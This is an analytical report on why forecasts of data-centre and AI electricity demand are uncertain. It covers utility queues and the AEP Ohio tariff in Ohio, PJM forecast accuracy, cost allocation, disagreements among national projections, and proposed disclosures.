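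Planners can correct some repeated requests more easily than others. *PJM Data Center Capacity & Peak Demand Forecast* (Stover and Patria, 2026), the slides for an independent forecast that PJM commissioned from Charles River Associates, separates true duplicates from projects that developers hold as options. If two utilities list the same building, a planner can delete one entry. If a developer has three sites but money for only one, the planner might count a third of each site's power, since nobody yet knows which one will be built.

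Other requests are speculative. A developer may have land but no tenant, or may only want to learn what a connection would cost. Even real projects often open late. *Better Load Forecasting Essential to Meeting Data Center Demand, Protecting Ratepayers* (2026), a press release from EPSA, a trade association of power generators, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that only 50% to 60% of the capacity scheduled for the next one to two years will open on time. A late project makes the forecast too high for the year the project was due, but it may still open later.

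Sites seldom draw all the power they contract for. In the Texas meter readings, approved data centres had a combined peak of about half their approved power.

The Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2025), which represents household customers, checked the total by estimating its cost. Utilities had asked PJM to add 32 GW by 2028, and the office calculated that building it would take more than $1 trillion in PJM's territory alone, about two and a half times what the largest technology companies spent on capital projects worldwide in 2025. Their spending is rising fast, so the sum is not impossible, but a very large share of that spending would have to go to PJM's territory.

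### Demand that requests miss

A connection request covers only what a developer has asked for so far. Meta announced its Hyperion campus in Louisiana in December 2024 at 2 GW and expanded the plan to 5 GW in 2026, according to Xie and colleagues. State regulators have approved three gas plants totaling about 2.26 GW to serve the campus, along with up to 1.5 GW of solar power. A forecast based on the original figure would have been 3 GW too low for this site alone.

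Utility records leave out behind-the-meter generation, and a forecast that ignores it can overestimate how much power the utility has to supply. The Stargate campus in Abilene, for example, is designed for 1.2 GW and has permits for about 360 MW of on-site gas turbines. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association says AEP's forecasts ignore such plants and are therefore too high, although developers plan more than 1.8 GW of on-site gas generation in the state.

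On-site plants and backup generators need different treatment because, as Xie and colleagues point out, plants meant to run routinely reduce the load on the grid, while backup generators meant for outages do not. Stover and Patria add that developers may use on-site generation only until a grid connection is ready. In that case the demand reaches the utility a few years late.

### A worked example: 100 GW of requests

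Suppose the utilities in a region hold requests for 100 GW. To estimate the peak load in a given year, a planner can multiply by three shares:

load = requests × share signed × share open by that year × peak draw as a share of contract

The shares below are illustrative, with central values close to the figures from Ohio, Goldman Sachs and AEP's forecasts. The last column shows the result when only that row's share changes.

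| Step | Central share | Power left | Range tried | Final load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer signs a binding contract | 20% | 20 GW | 10–40% | 3.3–13.2 GW |
| Site opens by the forecast year | 55% | 11 GW | 50–80% | 6.0–9.6 GW |
| Peak draw as a share of contract | 60% | 6.6 GW | 50–85% | 5.5–9.4 GW |

The central estimate of the load is 6.6 GW, and the range runs from 2.5 GW with all three shares at their lowest to 27 GW with all three at their highest. The share of developers who sign has the largest effect, and a utility can measure it by asking them to sign.

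Planners can also go wrong by leaving out a step. If they count every request as a project that will go ahead and apply only the other two shares, they get 33 GW. They can just as easily apply a discount twice. Most duplicates disappear when developers have to commit money, so a planner who starts from signed contracts and then halves them for duplicates will probably get too low an estimate.

The funnel also leaves out projects that nobody has requested yet. This matters little for a two-year forecast but a great deal for a ten-year one. Stover and Patria account for these projects by adding generic ones, whose total depends on a national demand model.

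### Ohio: 30 GW of requests and 5.6 GW of contracts

AEP Ohio, the state's largest electric utility, had requests from 50 data-centre customers for about 30 GW. Its customers' combined peak in recent years has been between 8 and 10.5 GW. It stopped accepting new data-centre connections and in 2024 asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) for a tariff, a set of prices and conditions, specific to data centres. RTO Insider's *AEP Ohio Asks PUCO for Data Center-specific Tariffs* reports that the utility first wanted developers to pay for 90% to 95% of their projected demand for ten years.

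The commission approved a settlement in July 2025. For certain parts of the bill, new data centres of 25 MW or more must now pay for at least 85% of the power they contract for, even if they use less. They also owe a fee if they leave early. They must pay for an engineering study and sign by set deadlines, or go to the back of the queue. According to a client alert from the law firm Vorys, a customer can ask AEP Ohio to try to transfer up to 25% of its contracted capacity to someone else.

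AEP Ohio's queue shrank quickly once its data-centre tariff took effect. Developers paid for studies covering about 13 GW and then signed contracts for 5,642 MW, according to the Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026). About 57% of the power dropped out at each step. Zach Miller, AEP Ohio's head of data-centre integration, told Tomich (2026), in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*, that the rules were meant to separate real projects from "tire kickers".

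This is good evidence that requiring a financial commitment removes weak requests. It does not show that the remaining developers will build, or that the others had no real plans. Some may have taken their projects to states with easier terms, in which case Ohio's forecast improved but national demand did not change.

The tariff also exempts about two thirds of AEP Ohio's contracted power. The utility had signed contracts for 12,219 MW before the commission approved the tariff, out of a total that is now nearly 18 GW, or at least 1.7 times its recent peak. AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* page says that customers already under contract are exempt for now, although a pending rate case could change that. Ford (2026) reports in *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs* that the commission ordered the utility in August 2026 to place further requirements on data centres.

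### The dispute over what AEP told PJM

The manufacturers' association says the fall from 30 GW did not correct any forecast, because AEP never used the 30 GW figure for planning. Its main complaint concerns the numbers that the parent company, American Electric Power (AEP), sends to PJM. According to the association, AEP took the 13 GW of projects that had requested studies and multiplied it by the minimum-payment percentage. When the new tariff raised that percentage from 60% to 85%, the forecast rose with it:

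13 GW × 60% = 7.8 GW

13 GW × 85% = 11.05 GW

The forecast rose by about 3.3 GW without any new projects. AEP disputes part of this account. Its *2025 Load Forecast Adjustments* (2025), a presentation to PJM, says the forecast includes only projects with signed agreements. The 12.2 GW of contracts signed before the tariff is close to the association's 13 GW, so AEP's starting figure may be better supported than its critics claim.

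The multiplier is hard to defend in either case. A minimum payment determines what a customer owes but does not indicate how much power it will draw. If Ohio's data centres peaked at half their contracted power, as the Texas sites did, 13 GW of contracts would produce a peak load of 6.5 GW.

In March 2026 the commission's staff reported that AEP Ohio had counted some data-centre growth more than once in its forecasts. By July the utility had cut its forecasts for several groups of commercial and industrial customers by as much as 33%, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *AEP Slashes Forecasts After OMA Challenge* (2026). The utility uses those forecasts to divide its costs among customers, so the mistake would have affected bills even if every data centre had opened.

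On 12 February 2026, the day AEP Ohio reported the smaller queue to regulators, its parent company told investors that it had added 28 GW in four months to its forecast of new load, only 3 GW of it in Ohio. Megaproject's *AEP Adds 28 GW in Four Months to Load Additions Forecast* quotes the chief executive, Bill Fehrman, as saying that the additions "are not speculative" because customers have signed agreements for all of them. Data centres make up 88% of the pipeline, but AEP includes cryptocurrency mines in that category, so the figure cannot be used to estimate AI demand.

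### PJM: forecasts that were too high and too low

PJM's older forecasts of total electricity use were usually too high. The manufacturers' association reproduces a chart from the Bipartisan Policy Center and Koomey's consultancy that shows the forecasts made before 2022 well above what customers later used.

Its recent short-term forecast for data centres was too low. PJM (2026) compared the large loads it had expected for July 2025 with the peaks that utilities later reported:

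| Utility area | Forecast (MW) | Actual (MW) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (Virginia) | 4,970 | 5,563 | +12% |
| AEP | 1,761 | 1,726 | −2% |
| Commonwealth Edison (Illinois) | 546 | 623 | +14% |
| Public Service Electric & Gas (New Jersey) | 289 | 255 | −12% |
| Total | 7,566 | 8,167 | +8% |

The table leaves out areas for which PJM published no actual load. The result is reassuring about AEP, whose forecasts have drawn the most criticism, but the test is weak. PJM published the forecast in January 2025, six months before the peak. By then, most of the sites that would be running in July were already connected or nearly finished, so the result provides almost no evidence about whether the forecast for 2030 is right.

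PJM plans to publish its comparison of forecast and actual loads every May, according to Boyd's *Data Center Accuracy Report* (2026). The actual loads come from the same utilities that supply the forecasts, and they may include some customers that are not data centres. PJM also withholds figures that would reveal a single customer's load. Even so, a yearly record will let outsiders calculate the size of forecast errors two, three and five years ahead, which anyone using the forecast to justify a power plant needs to know.

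Starting with its 2026 forecast, PJM requires projects in the next few years to have a firm commitment, such as a service or construction agreement, and only these projects can affect the capacity auction. PJM still counts later projects, but at reduced power because they are less certain. In its January forecast, PJM (2026) lowered the expected summer peak by 2,564 MW for 2026, 4,414 MW for 2028 and 1,630 MW for 2031, partly because of new assumptions about electric vehicles and the economy.

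The cuts apply only to the near term. In the *2026 PJM Long-Term Load Forecast* (Mooney, 2026), the winter forecast fell by about 7,100 MW for 2029 but rose by about 11,500 MW for 2039. PJM still expects its summer peak to grow by 65.7 GW over ten years, to 222 GW.

The grid may be unable to serve that much load. Stover and Patria compared PJM's 2026 forecast with the power plants that companies can realistically build, given shortages of turbines, transformers and construction firms. They projected a shortfall starting in 2027 and reaching about 30 GW in the early 2030s. Some data centres would then have to wait, generate their own power or move to another region.

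Charles River Associates therefore limits its demand forecast to what suppliers can deliver. Without limits, for example, demand of 100 GW growing by 17% a year would reach 117 GW after one year and 137 GW after two. If supply caps demand at 105 GW in the first year and the cap then disappears, the forecast for the second year is 105 GW plus 17%, or 123 GW. The firm treats the missing 14 GW as lost, reasoning that users will have found more efficient methods or given up.

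This is probably more realistic than a forecast without limits, but it could mislead PJM if used in the capacity auction. A forecast that is low because power is scarce would lead PJM to buy less capacity and could prolong the scarcity. PJM would be better off publishing both the demand that customers want to connect and the load it expects to be able to serve.

### Texas: miners before AI

Texas received large connection requests from Bitcoin miners before AI developers arrived. Mining accounted for 3% of local peak demand in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2024 the EIA estimated that miners, data centres and other large flexible customers could use 10% of the electricity on the state's main grid in 2025.

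Miners also build in stages. Riot Platforms' mine in Corsicana has a first phase of 400 MW and a planned total of 1 GW, so a forecast that counted the full plan would show two and a half times the load of the first phase. The later phases depend largely on the price of bitcoin, so a miner's request is a poor guide to demand several years ahead. An AI developer's later phases depend on financing, chips and customers, and a planner can at least ask for evidence of these.

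ERCOT counts only part of Bitcoin miners' load when power is short, because many miners switch off then. Applying the same discount to AI sites would be unsafe unless their contracts require them to cut their use during shortages.

### Which remedies work

Deposits and minimum payments have the best evidence, mainly from Ohio. They work because a developer with five requests for one project will not pay for all five. But they protect only against costs the utility can charge to that customer. A forecast can raise the capacity price across PJM's thirteen states, and a cancellation payment to AEP Ohio would not reimburse households in New Jersey for that increase.

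Disclosing duplicate requests costs honest developers less than paying a deposit. Texas's Senate Bill 6 of 2025 requires customers asking for 75 MW or more to tell the utility about any similar request that could lead them to withdraw. PJM also plans to look for duplicates, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *PJM Sells Urgency, OMA Says Prove It*. There is little evidence yet on how many duplicates Texas or PJM will find. Developers often use separate companies and confidentiality agreements, so grid operators would probably have to compare their lists with one another to catch a project filed in both Ohio and Texas.

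**Staged forecasts** give a project more weight as it passes milestones such as buying land, paying for a study, signing a contract and starting construction. Xie and colleagues recommend them, and PJM's division between firm and non-firm projects is a simple version. The weights should come from records of past projects. In Ohio, for example, 43% of the power requested by projects that reached the study stage was later contracted. That figure covers one utility in one year, which is too little to set a national figure, but every utility could publish its own.

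**Outside review** has already changed numbers in Ohio. A reviewer needs the project list to do this well, and utilities usually keep it confidential.

### Who should pay if the load does not arrive

Utilities argue that if they wait for certainty they will build too late, since a plant or line takes years longer to build than a data centre. Asim Haque, a PJM executive, told Kowalski that dismissing load growth as unreal was "naive and irresponsible". Fehrman expects AEP's power needs to nearly double by 2030, according to WYSU's *AEP expects to double total power needed by 2030* (2026).

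The Congressional Research Service notes that growth can also lower other customers' bills by spreading fixed costs over more users. In *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge*, a policy brief from the free-market Buckeye Institute, Prabhakar (2026) opposes AEP Ohio's tariff and argues that utilities should design rates to welcome large, flexible customers.

Consumer advocates reply that existing customers should not have to bear the financial risk of projects that may never open. Ohio's consumer counsel, Maureen Willis, says many of the state's smaller transmission projects get no independent check of whether they are worth their cost. Her office asked federal regulators in 2023 to require such checks and was still waiting for an answer in September 2026.

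A simple example shows when each side is right. An invented utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year and customers with a combined demand of 10 GW, so each kilowatt costs $100 a year. A data centre then asks for 2 GW:

| What happens | Annual cost | Demand that pays | Cost per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opens and needs no new equipment | $1.0 billion | 12 GW | $83 |
| It opens and needs $300 million a year of new equipment | $1.3 billion | 12 GW | $108 |
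| The utility builds the equipment but the site never opens | $1.3 billion | 10 GW | $130 |
| The same, but the developer pays for 85% of its contract | $1.3 billion | 11.7 GW | $111 |

The data centre lowers other customers' bills only if the new equipment costs less than $200 million a year. If the project is cancelled, a minimum payment prevents most of the increase in other customers' bills, but they still pay more than they did at the start. In Louisiana, Meta has contracted to cover the revenue required for the plants serving Hyperion, which leaves other customers with less of the cancellation risk.

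Some consumer advocates want to go further and make data centres pay for new capacity of their own. BG Independent Media's *Energy market watchers see Ohio electric bills rising* describes one "bring your own" proposal. EPSA, which represents independent generators, argues instead that its members' investors, not captive customers, lose money if a competitive power plant turns out not to be needed. That is true of the plant itself, but a high forecast also raises the capacity price those members receive.

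The strongest position is that utilities should plan early and charge the customers whose requests make the planning necessary. Utilities can begin slow, inexpensive work, such as choosing routes and applying for permits, while requests are still uncertain. They should wait for signed contracts and financial security before ordering equipment that only one customer would use.

### Federal and state action

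On 15 September 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Load Forecasting Enhancement Act (H.R. 9332), which still needed the Senate's approval. The bipartisan bill, from the Ohio Republican Troy Balderson, aims to make electricity demand forecasts more accurate and transparent. EPSA supports it because better forecasts would show investors where new plants are needed.

Another bill before Congress, the Preventing Rate Inflation in Consumer Energy Act, would require data centres above a certain size to generate all the electricity they use. This would remove these sites from utilities' forecasts, so planners would need another way to find out how much gas and equipment they required.

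The chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission questioned grid operators about the accuracy of their forecasts in autumn 2025, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *FERC Chair Addresses Load Forecast Accuracy* (2025). *Ohio manufacturers say utilities inflating demand forecasts* (Tomich, 2026) describes a legislative proposal in Ohio that would require state regulators to vet and approve utilities' projections. PJM has added a state review of large additions before it accepts them, and it plans to use third-party reviewers as well.

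A state can reject an inflated request from its own utility, but it can't tell whether another state's forecast includes the same project. Checking for duplicates would require a federal agency or a group of grid operators with access to project names. The EIA's planned survey would not reveal them, because it covers only past use.

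## Why published AI forecasts disagree, and what each should disclose

State regulators who question a utility's forecast can compare it with a national projection, but the national projections disagree too. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation funded largely by electric utilities, collected nine recent projections for US data centres. Their figures for 2030 range from 235 TWh to more than 1,000 TWh (Masanet, 2026, *Estimating data center water use*). The lowest is only 43 TWh above the Berkeley laboratory's estimate for 2024, and the highest is more than five times that estimate.

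### The projections side by side

EPRI made its own projection by counting sites. Blanford, Wilson and colleagues, in *Powering Intelligence*, started from state-level records of data centres that are operating, under construction or announced. Their three scenarios differ in how many of the unfinished projects open by 2030. EPRI (2026) gives the shares:

| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
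|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

The Berkeley laboratory counts equipment instead, using shipments of servers and chips. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, tried both approaches in 2026. Utility Dive, a trade news site, reports that the firm's base case, which includes projects it thinks likely to go ahead, reaches 118 GW in 2030. The firm's forecast based on expected deliveries of AI chips is 42 GW higher.

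EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), the US government's long-term energy forecast, looks much further ahead. EIA's *Data center server energy use grows across the commercial building stock* (2026) gives a range of 446 to 818 TWh in 2050 for servers alone. According to Utility Dive, the agency reached the upper figure by assuming that the number of AI servers grows exponentially until 2050 and that computing efficiency improves only at its historical pace.

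| Projection | What it covers | Starting point | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPRI | All data centres, plus cryptocurrency mines | 177–192 TWh in 2024 | Sites open, under construction and planned | 380–790 TWh in 2030 |
| Berkeley laboratory | All data centres, without mines | 192 TWh in 2024 | Equipment shipped and still in use | 649 TWh in 2030 (521–843) |
| BloombergNEF, projects | Data-centre capacity | 47 GW at the end of 2025 | Projects likely to open | 118 GW in 2030 |
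| BloombergNEF, chips | Data-centre capacity | 47 GW at the end of 2025 | Expected deliveries of AI chips | About 160 GW in 2030 |
| EIA | Servers only | About 50 TWh in 2020 | Growth of servers in commercial buildings | 446–818 TWh in 2050 |

### Differences of definition

Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts measure different things. Figures in gigawatts cause the most confusion, because they can refer to average draw or to capacity. *Climate Considerations in the Era of AI*, a set of EPRI slides (Scott, 2026), gives a 2030 range of 45 to 94 GW, while Blanford and colleagues give 56 to 132 GW for the same scenarios. The slides seem to use average draw, because 94 GW all year comes to 823 TWh, close to the 790 TWh of the high scenario. Blanford and colleagues' figures are the nominal capacity for computers.

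The Berkeley laboratory uses yet another measure, the capacity of grid connections. It converts its projected 649 TWh into 148 GW by assuming that data centres use half of the power they request. That is more gigawatts than in EPRI's high scenario, although the laboratory projects 141 TWh less energy.

BloombergNEF's 118 GW forecast is harder to compare with the others because Utility Dive describes the figure both as demand and as installed capacity. If it is installed capacity and sites draw half of it on average, they would use about 517 TWh a year. If it is average demand, they would use 1,034 TWh, which would put the forecast at the top of EPRI's comparison. The lower figure is probably right, because BloombergNEF's analysts place their forecast in the middle of other firms' estimates.

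Percentages can also mislead, because forecasts divide by different national totals. EPRI's high scenario of 790 TWh is 17% of US electricity in 2030, but the laboratory's upper bound of 843 TWh is 15.3%. EPRI's figures imply a national total of about 4,650 TWh, and the laboratory's imply about 5,500 TWh. The laboratory's total comes from a forecast by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid. Divided by EPRI's total, the laboratory's upper bound would be 18%.

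Different definitions can hide a disagreement. EPRI's estimate for 2024 looks the same as the laboratory's, but EPRI includes cryptocurrency mines and the laboratory doesn't. The EIA put American mining at about 70 TWh in 2023. Subtracting that from EPRI's figure would leave 107 to 122 TWh for everything else, far below the laboratory's 192 TWh. Either EPRI counts much less mining than the EIA did, or EPRI and the laboratory disagree about ordinary data centres by tens of terawatt-hours.

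None of these projections is for AI alone. EPRI puts AI at 15% to 25% of data centres' present electricity use. In the Berkeley reference case, AI servers account for 55% of the 2030 total of 649 TWh, or about 357 TWh. Overhead raises this to about 405 TWh, at the PUE of 1.136 that the laboratory expects for buildings that serve AI. Storage and network equipment would add a little more. Quoting 649 TWh as AI's demand therefore overstates it by up to 60%. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) covers only AI's power needs, so its gigawatt figures do not belong on the same chart as these projections.

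### Where the forecasters really disagree

The Berkeley laboratory and the IEA both estimate demand by counting equipment, and Smith and colleagues consider the two methods broadly consistent. But the IEA's 2025 report projected about 430 TWh for the United States in 2030, a third less than the laboratory's projection. Part of the gap comes from timing, since the laboratory had shipment data up to November 2025. Timing can't explain all of it, because the IEA hardly changed its world projection in 2026.

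The two projections are hard to reconcile. If the world uses 950 TWh in 2030, as the IEA projects, and the United States uses 649 TWh, all other countries combined will use 301 TWh. By the same two sources, they used about 250 TWh in 2025, so their use would grow by only 20% in five years while American use nearly tripled. At least one of the projections is probably wrong.

The forecasts differ most on whether suppliers can keep up with demand. The IEA expects shortages to hold growth back, while the laboratory doesn't model them. The laboratory may also count some foreign demand as American, because the market research firm that supplies its data, IDC, uses world shipments of custom AI chips as its US figure. Smith and colleagues found no data that would let them correct this, and they note that Google rents out its custom chips in Hong Kong, the Netherlands and Taiwan.

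The EIA's forecast differs even more from the Berkeley laboratory's. In the laboratory's reference case, AI and ordinary servers together use about 425 TWh in 2030. The low end of the EIA's range reaches a similar level, 446 TWh, only in 2050, and even its high case for that year is less than twice the laboratory's 2030 figure. Cooling doesn't explain the gap, because neither figure includes it. OK Energy Today's *Data center electricity use on the rise* (2026), a reprint of the EIA's analysis, describes space cooling and ventilation as separate uses that support the servers. A regulator who used the EIA's outlook to plan for the 2030s would expect a much smaller industry than one who used the laboratory's.

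Analysts also disagree about which method produces higher forecasts. Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026) attributes part of the spread to method and warns that connection requests, unlike hardware shipments, lead to overestimates. BloombergNEF's chip-based forecast, however, is higher than its project-based one, probably because the firm had already dropped the projects it thought unlikely, whereas a chip forecast can include chips that will have nowhere to plug in. How strictly an analyst filters the projects or chips seems to matter more than which of the two the forecast is based on.

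The rest of the spread comes largely from when the forecasts were published. Rhodium Group observes that newer estimates tend to be higher, and that EPRI recently raised its 2030 figures by 55% to 65%. BloombergNEF raised its own by 52% within a year. Scott's chart still shows EPRI's 2024 scenarios next to the 2026 ones that replaced them, so some of the apparent disagreement is just the difference between EPRI's old and new scenarios.

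### Why the spread is not a confidence interval

The nine projections range from 235 to 1,000 TWh, but the true figure could fall outside that range. A 90% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value nine times in ten. This range has no such property, because the projections are not a random sample and several share the same sources and therefore the same errors. Adding one careless projection would widen the range, and removing the outdated ones would narrow it, although neither would change how much electricity data centres will use.

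The range within a single projection isn't a confidence interval. EPRI attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. Smith and colleagues describe their range of 521 to 843 TWh as a stress test and consider it unlikely that every input would reach its extreme at once. Their high bound assumes high values for five inputs: custom chip shipments, chip lifetime, idle power, and server use for training and for inference. If each independently had a one-in-ten chance of being that high, the chance of all five would be one in 100,000.

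But the inputs may well be related. A surge in demand for AI would lead companies to buy more chips, keep them busier and retire them later. If the five inputs always moved together, the chance would be one in ten. The laboratory doesn't choose between these cases, so 843 TWh could be a remote possibility or a fairly ordinary one.

Actual use could also exceed the high bound, which includes 15% more custom chips than the reference case but no more graphics processors. The laboratory's other scenarios imply that 15% more graphics processors would add about 56 TWh to the reference case. On the low side, a shortage of grid power, which none of the scenarios includes, could keep demand below 521 TWh.

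Forecasts can go wrong quickly, as BloombergNEF's recent record suggests. American data centres had more than 47 GW of capacity by the end of 2025, 16% more than the firm had forecast. For Texas, the firm forecast 7.4 GW and now estimates 8.9 GW, 20% more.

Local errors matter more for planning than national ones. Xie and colleagues point out that large sites cluster, so mistakes about where and when they open do not average out. A national total could be right while one utility builds too much and another too little. EPRI's state projections have wide ranges. For example, it projects that data centres could use between 39% and 57% of Virginia's electricity in 2030.

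### A worked sum: 10 GW of AI servers

The effect of a missing number is easiest to see in a small example. Suppose that companies own AI servers with a combined nameplate power of 10 GW, and nobody outside knows exactly how they use them:

electricity (TWh) = 10 GW × 8.76 × share switched on × load factor × PUE

Suppose the share of servers switched on is between 0.8 and 1.0, the load factor of the running servers is between 0.6 and 0.9, and the PUE is between 1.1 and 1.4. The servers use 46 TWh a year if every input is at its lowest, 74 TWh if every input is in the middle of its range, and 110 TWh if every input is at its highest.

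In the third column below, one input varies while the other two stay at their middle values. The fourth column shows the uncertainty that remains if someone discloses that the input is at its middle value and the other two stay unknown.

| Input | Range | Result when only this input varies | Range left after disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load factor | 0.6–0.9 | 59–89 TWh | 58–92 TWh |
| PUE | 1.1–1.4 | 65–83 TWh | 53–99 TWh |
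| Share switched on | 0.8–1.0 | 66–82 TWh | 52–99 TWh |

Disclosing the load factor nearly halves the width of the range, from 64 to 34 TWh. Disclosing either of the others cuts it by about a quarter.

The full range also overstates the uncertainty if the inputs are unrelated. If the three inputs vary independently and every value within each range is equally likely, about 90% of results fall between roughly 57 and 93 TWh. That probability depends on assumptions about how likely each value is, which nobody has the data to confirm.

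Even a load factor range of 0.6 to 0.9 may be too high. The Berkeley laboratory's utilisation figures for 2030 are 80% for training and 20% for inference. They average 32% because the laboratory expects only about a fifth of AI server power to go to training. With the laboratory's idle draw of 20% of rated power, and the busy draw of 80% that the National Laboratory of the Rockies measured, the load factor is only 0.39. With the other two inputs in the middle of their ranges, the 10 GW of servers would use 38 TWh, which is below the bottom of the example's range.

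Other projections use higher load factors. De Vries-Gao assumed 65%. EPRI's scenarios, combined with the computer-only figures Masanet derives from them, imply that computers draw 60% of their nominal capacity in the low scenario and 53% in the high one. EPRI's percentages are not quite comparable with the others, because EPRI measures against what the building can supply and the others measure against the hardware's rated power. Even so, forecasters differ about the load factor by much more than a few percentage points.

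There is little evidence to settle the matter. The laboratory's previous report assumed 40% utilisation for inference. Smith and colleagues halved that figure after several industry experts told them it was too high. They acknowledge that no verifiable data confirms the new one. Experts also disagreed about idle power. Some thought it could reach 50% of rated power in AI data centres, where owners keep servers ready to respond quickly, but a hardware architect at a large chip company confirmed the original assumption of 20%. Measurements from a few hundred servers in ordinary commercial use would be better evidence than any of these opinions.

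PUE is less of a problem than the example suggests, provided that everyone measures it the same way. An international standard allows three categories of measurement. Masanet explains that in the two less strict ones, the figure for the computers includes some of the electricity lost on the way to them. Suppose a site uses 120 units of electricity, of which 100 reach the computers and 5 are lost in the wiring and power equipment just before them. Its PUE is 1.20 by the strict method and 1.14 if the 5 lost units are counted as computer use. An analyst who multiplied the 100 units by 1.14 would get 114, which is 5% too low. A PUE is therefore of limited use without its measurement category.

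The example also takes the 10 GW as given, whereas a real forecaster has to estimate it. A 15% error in the nameplate total in either direction, the same adjustment that the laboratory tests for chip shipments, would give a central result anywhere from 63 to 85 TWh. That range is wider than the one from varying either the PUE or the share switched on.

### What reviewers have asked for

Outsiders have long complained that they cannot check these inputs. In *Sources of data center energy estimates* (2022), David Mytton and Masaō Ashtine collected 258 estimates from 46 publications that appeared between 2007 and 2021, and traced the 676 sources behind them. Only 31% of the sources were peer-reviewed publications, and another 38% were reports without peer review. The web link no longer worked for 11%, and the citation was too vague to trace for 10%. Many estimates depended on private data from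 IDC or the network equipment maker Cisco.

The Berkeley laboratory still buys its shipment data from IDC, so its best-documented model starts from figures that few readers can see. The figures may still be right, since IDC's analysts combine manufacturers' reports, production data and revenue with interviews across the industry, and probably know more than anyone outside the chip companies. But they estimate unit sales partly by dividing revenue by an assumed average price that readers can't check.

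After reviewing 128 blockchain studies, Sai and Vranken wrote codes of conduct for five kinds of research: energy models, literature reviews, statistical analyses, case studies and experiments. Lei, Masanet and Koomey had already published best practices in 2021 for estimating blockchains' energy use. But good conduct can't make up for the lack of empirical data that Sai and Vranken found, because publishing every step of a calculation doesn't make an assumed efficiency more accurate.

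Masanet's October 2026 review adapts this kind of advice to estimates of data centres' water use. Several of its 14 proposed practices apply directly to the electricity projection that a water estimate starts from. Analysts should publish the underlying data, state whether the projection assumes fast or slow growth, and explain why it is a better choice than the others available. They should also state whether it covers all data centres, only publicly identified ones, or only AI. The PUE has to cover the same buildings and years as the electricity figure.

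Masanet shows that, without this discipline, an analyst using published values could estimate that American data centres will consume either 66 billion or 1.5 trillion litres of water on site in 2030. The electricity projection accounts for a factor of two, based on EPRI's low and high scenarios, and the water used per kilowatt-hour accounts for a factor of about eleven. Using the lowest and highest projections in the wider literature would give a factor of four or five from electricity alone.

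Masanet also scored 31 water studies against the 14 practices. Many did reasonably well at stating their inputs and scope, making their results replicable and dealing with uncertainty. They did worse at justifying their inputs and at choosing inputs that fitted the places and years studied. Requiring forecasters to publish their inputs would not fix these weaknesses unless they also had to defend their choices, because a forecaster can publish an unsuitable number and cite it correctly.

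### Who should disclose what

Different organisations hold the missing numbers, so no single rule could reach them all:

| Who holds it | What to disclose | Uncertainty it removes | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre operators | Annual electricity, computer capacity and PUE (with its category), for groups of similar sites | Load factor and overhead | Rivals could work out how busy a company's chips are |
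| Data-centre operators | Electricity used by AI servers, listed separately | What counts as AI | Many buildings mix AI with other work |
| Chip makers | Accelerators sold, by model, year and country | Size of the installed stock | Contracts with customers are confidential |
| Utilities | Contracted power, metered peak and annual energy for data centres as a class | How many projects open and how fast they fill | A total may expose a single customer |
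| Modellers | Code, inputs and dated versions | Whether two results differ because of data or method | Licences forbid publishing purchased data |
| Modellers | Past projections compared with metered use | How large the errors usually are | A scenario is not a forecast |

Based on the worked calculation, disclosing the operators' load factors should come first. Chip sales should come next, because an error in the number of chips affects every later step of the calculation. Sales figures by country would also show how many custom chips go abroad.

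Sales figures also need to be defined. IDC forecasts sales of future high-end chips in units equivalent to one current Nvidia model, the B300, because it doesn't yet know how large later chips will be. Smith and colleagues therefore assign the B300's power to each of these units. Multiplying the same forecast by the higher power of a newer, larger chip would overstate demand, even though both inputs were correct.

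A laboratory whose licence prevents it from publishing a purchased dataset can still publish its code, with yearly totals in place of the detailed records. Smith and colleagues do part of this by publishing a table of the main values in every scenario. The code behind *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* is already in a public repository. The paper's supplement also checks the results against a separate set of PUE values that take climate into account, and tests several assumptions about how much of their capacity the sites use.

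Dating each version of a forecast takes little effort and prevents a good deal of confusion. One EPRI document puts data centres' share of Virginia's electricity in 2030 at 39% to 57%, and another puts it at 41% to 59%. One range may correct the other, but readers need a list of changes to know which to use.

Keeping old versions of the inputs is just as useful. The Berkeley team compared successive releases of the chip forecasts it had bought. The newest releases put 2030 shipments up to 50% lower than the earlier ones had, while the revenue forecast had gone up, because the industry was moving towards fewer, more expensive and more powerful chips. Someone who saw only the lower shipment forecast would have concluded that electricity demand was shrinking.

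A scenario isn't a forecast, but its conditions can still be checked. In 2030, for example, anyone with a list of projects can see whether three quarters of the sites in advanced planning have opened, which is one condition of EPRI's medium scenario. If they have, and the scenario's other conditions have held, but data centres use much less than 13% of the country's electricity, the mistake is in the estimate of how fully the sites run or of the national total.

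### What has a track record

Bitcoin researchers have tried most of the disclosures recommended in the table for modellers and some of those for manufacturers. Published code exposed the errors in Mora's 2017 estimate, and Canaan's sales figures helped Cambridge correct its index. Cambridge also dates and explains its revisions to the index.

Only some of the disclosures in the table have been tried for AI, through the EU's reporting scheme, ERCOT's metered peaks and Google's past reporting of machine learning's share of its energy use. Reporting chip sales by model and country, regular figures from every large operator for AI's share of its energy use, and the EIA's national survey are still only proposals.

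Forecasters have only begun to check their old forecasts against what happened. PJM's first comparison covered only a six-month horizon. BloombergNEF's covers a longer period, but the firm compared its forecast with its own estimate of what companies had built. If its tracking misses some sites, both the forecast and the estimate will be too low, and the error will look smaller than it is.

A useful score requires the forecaster to specify in advance the quantity, the data centres, the year and how far ahead the forecast is made. It also requires a simple baseline for comparison, such as a forecast that last year's growth will continue. A model that is no more accurate than this baseline adds little, however detailed its inputs.

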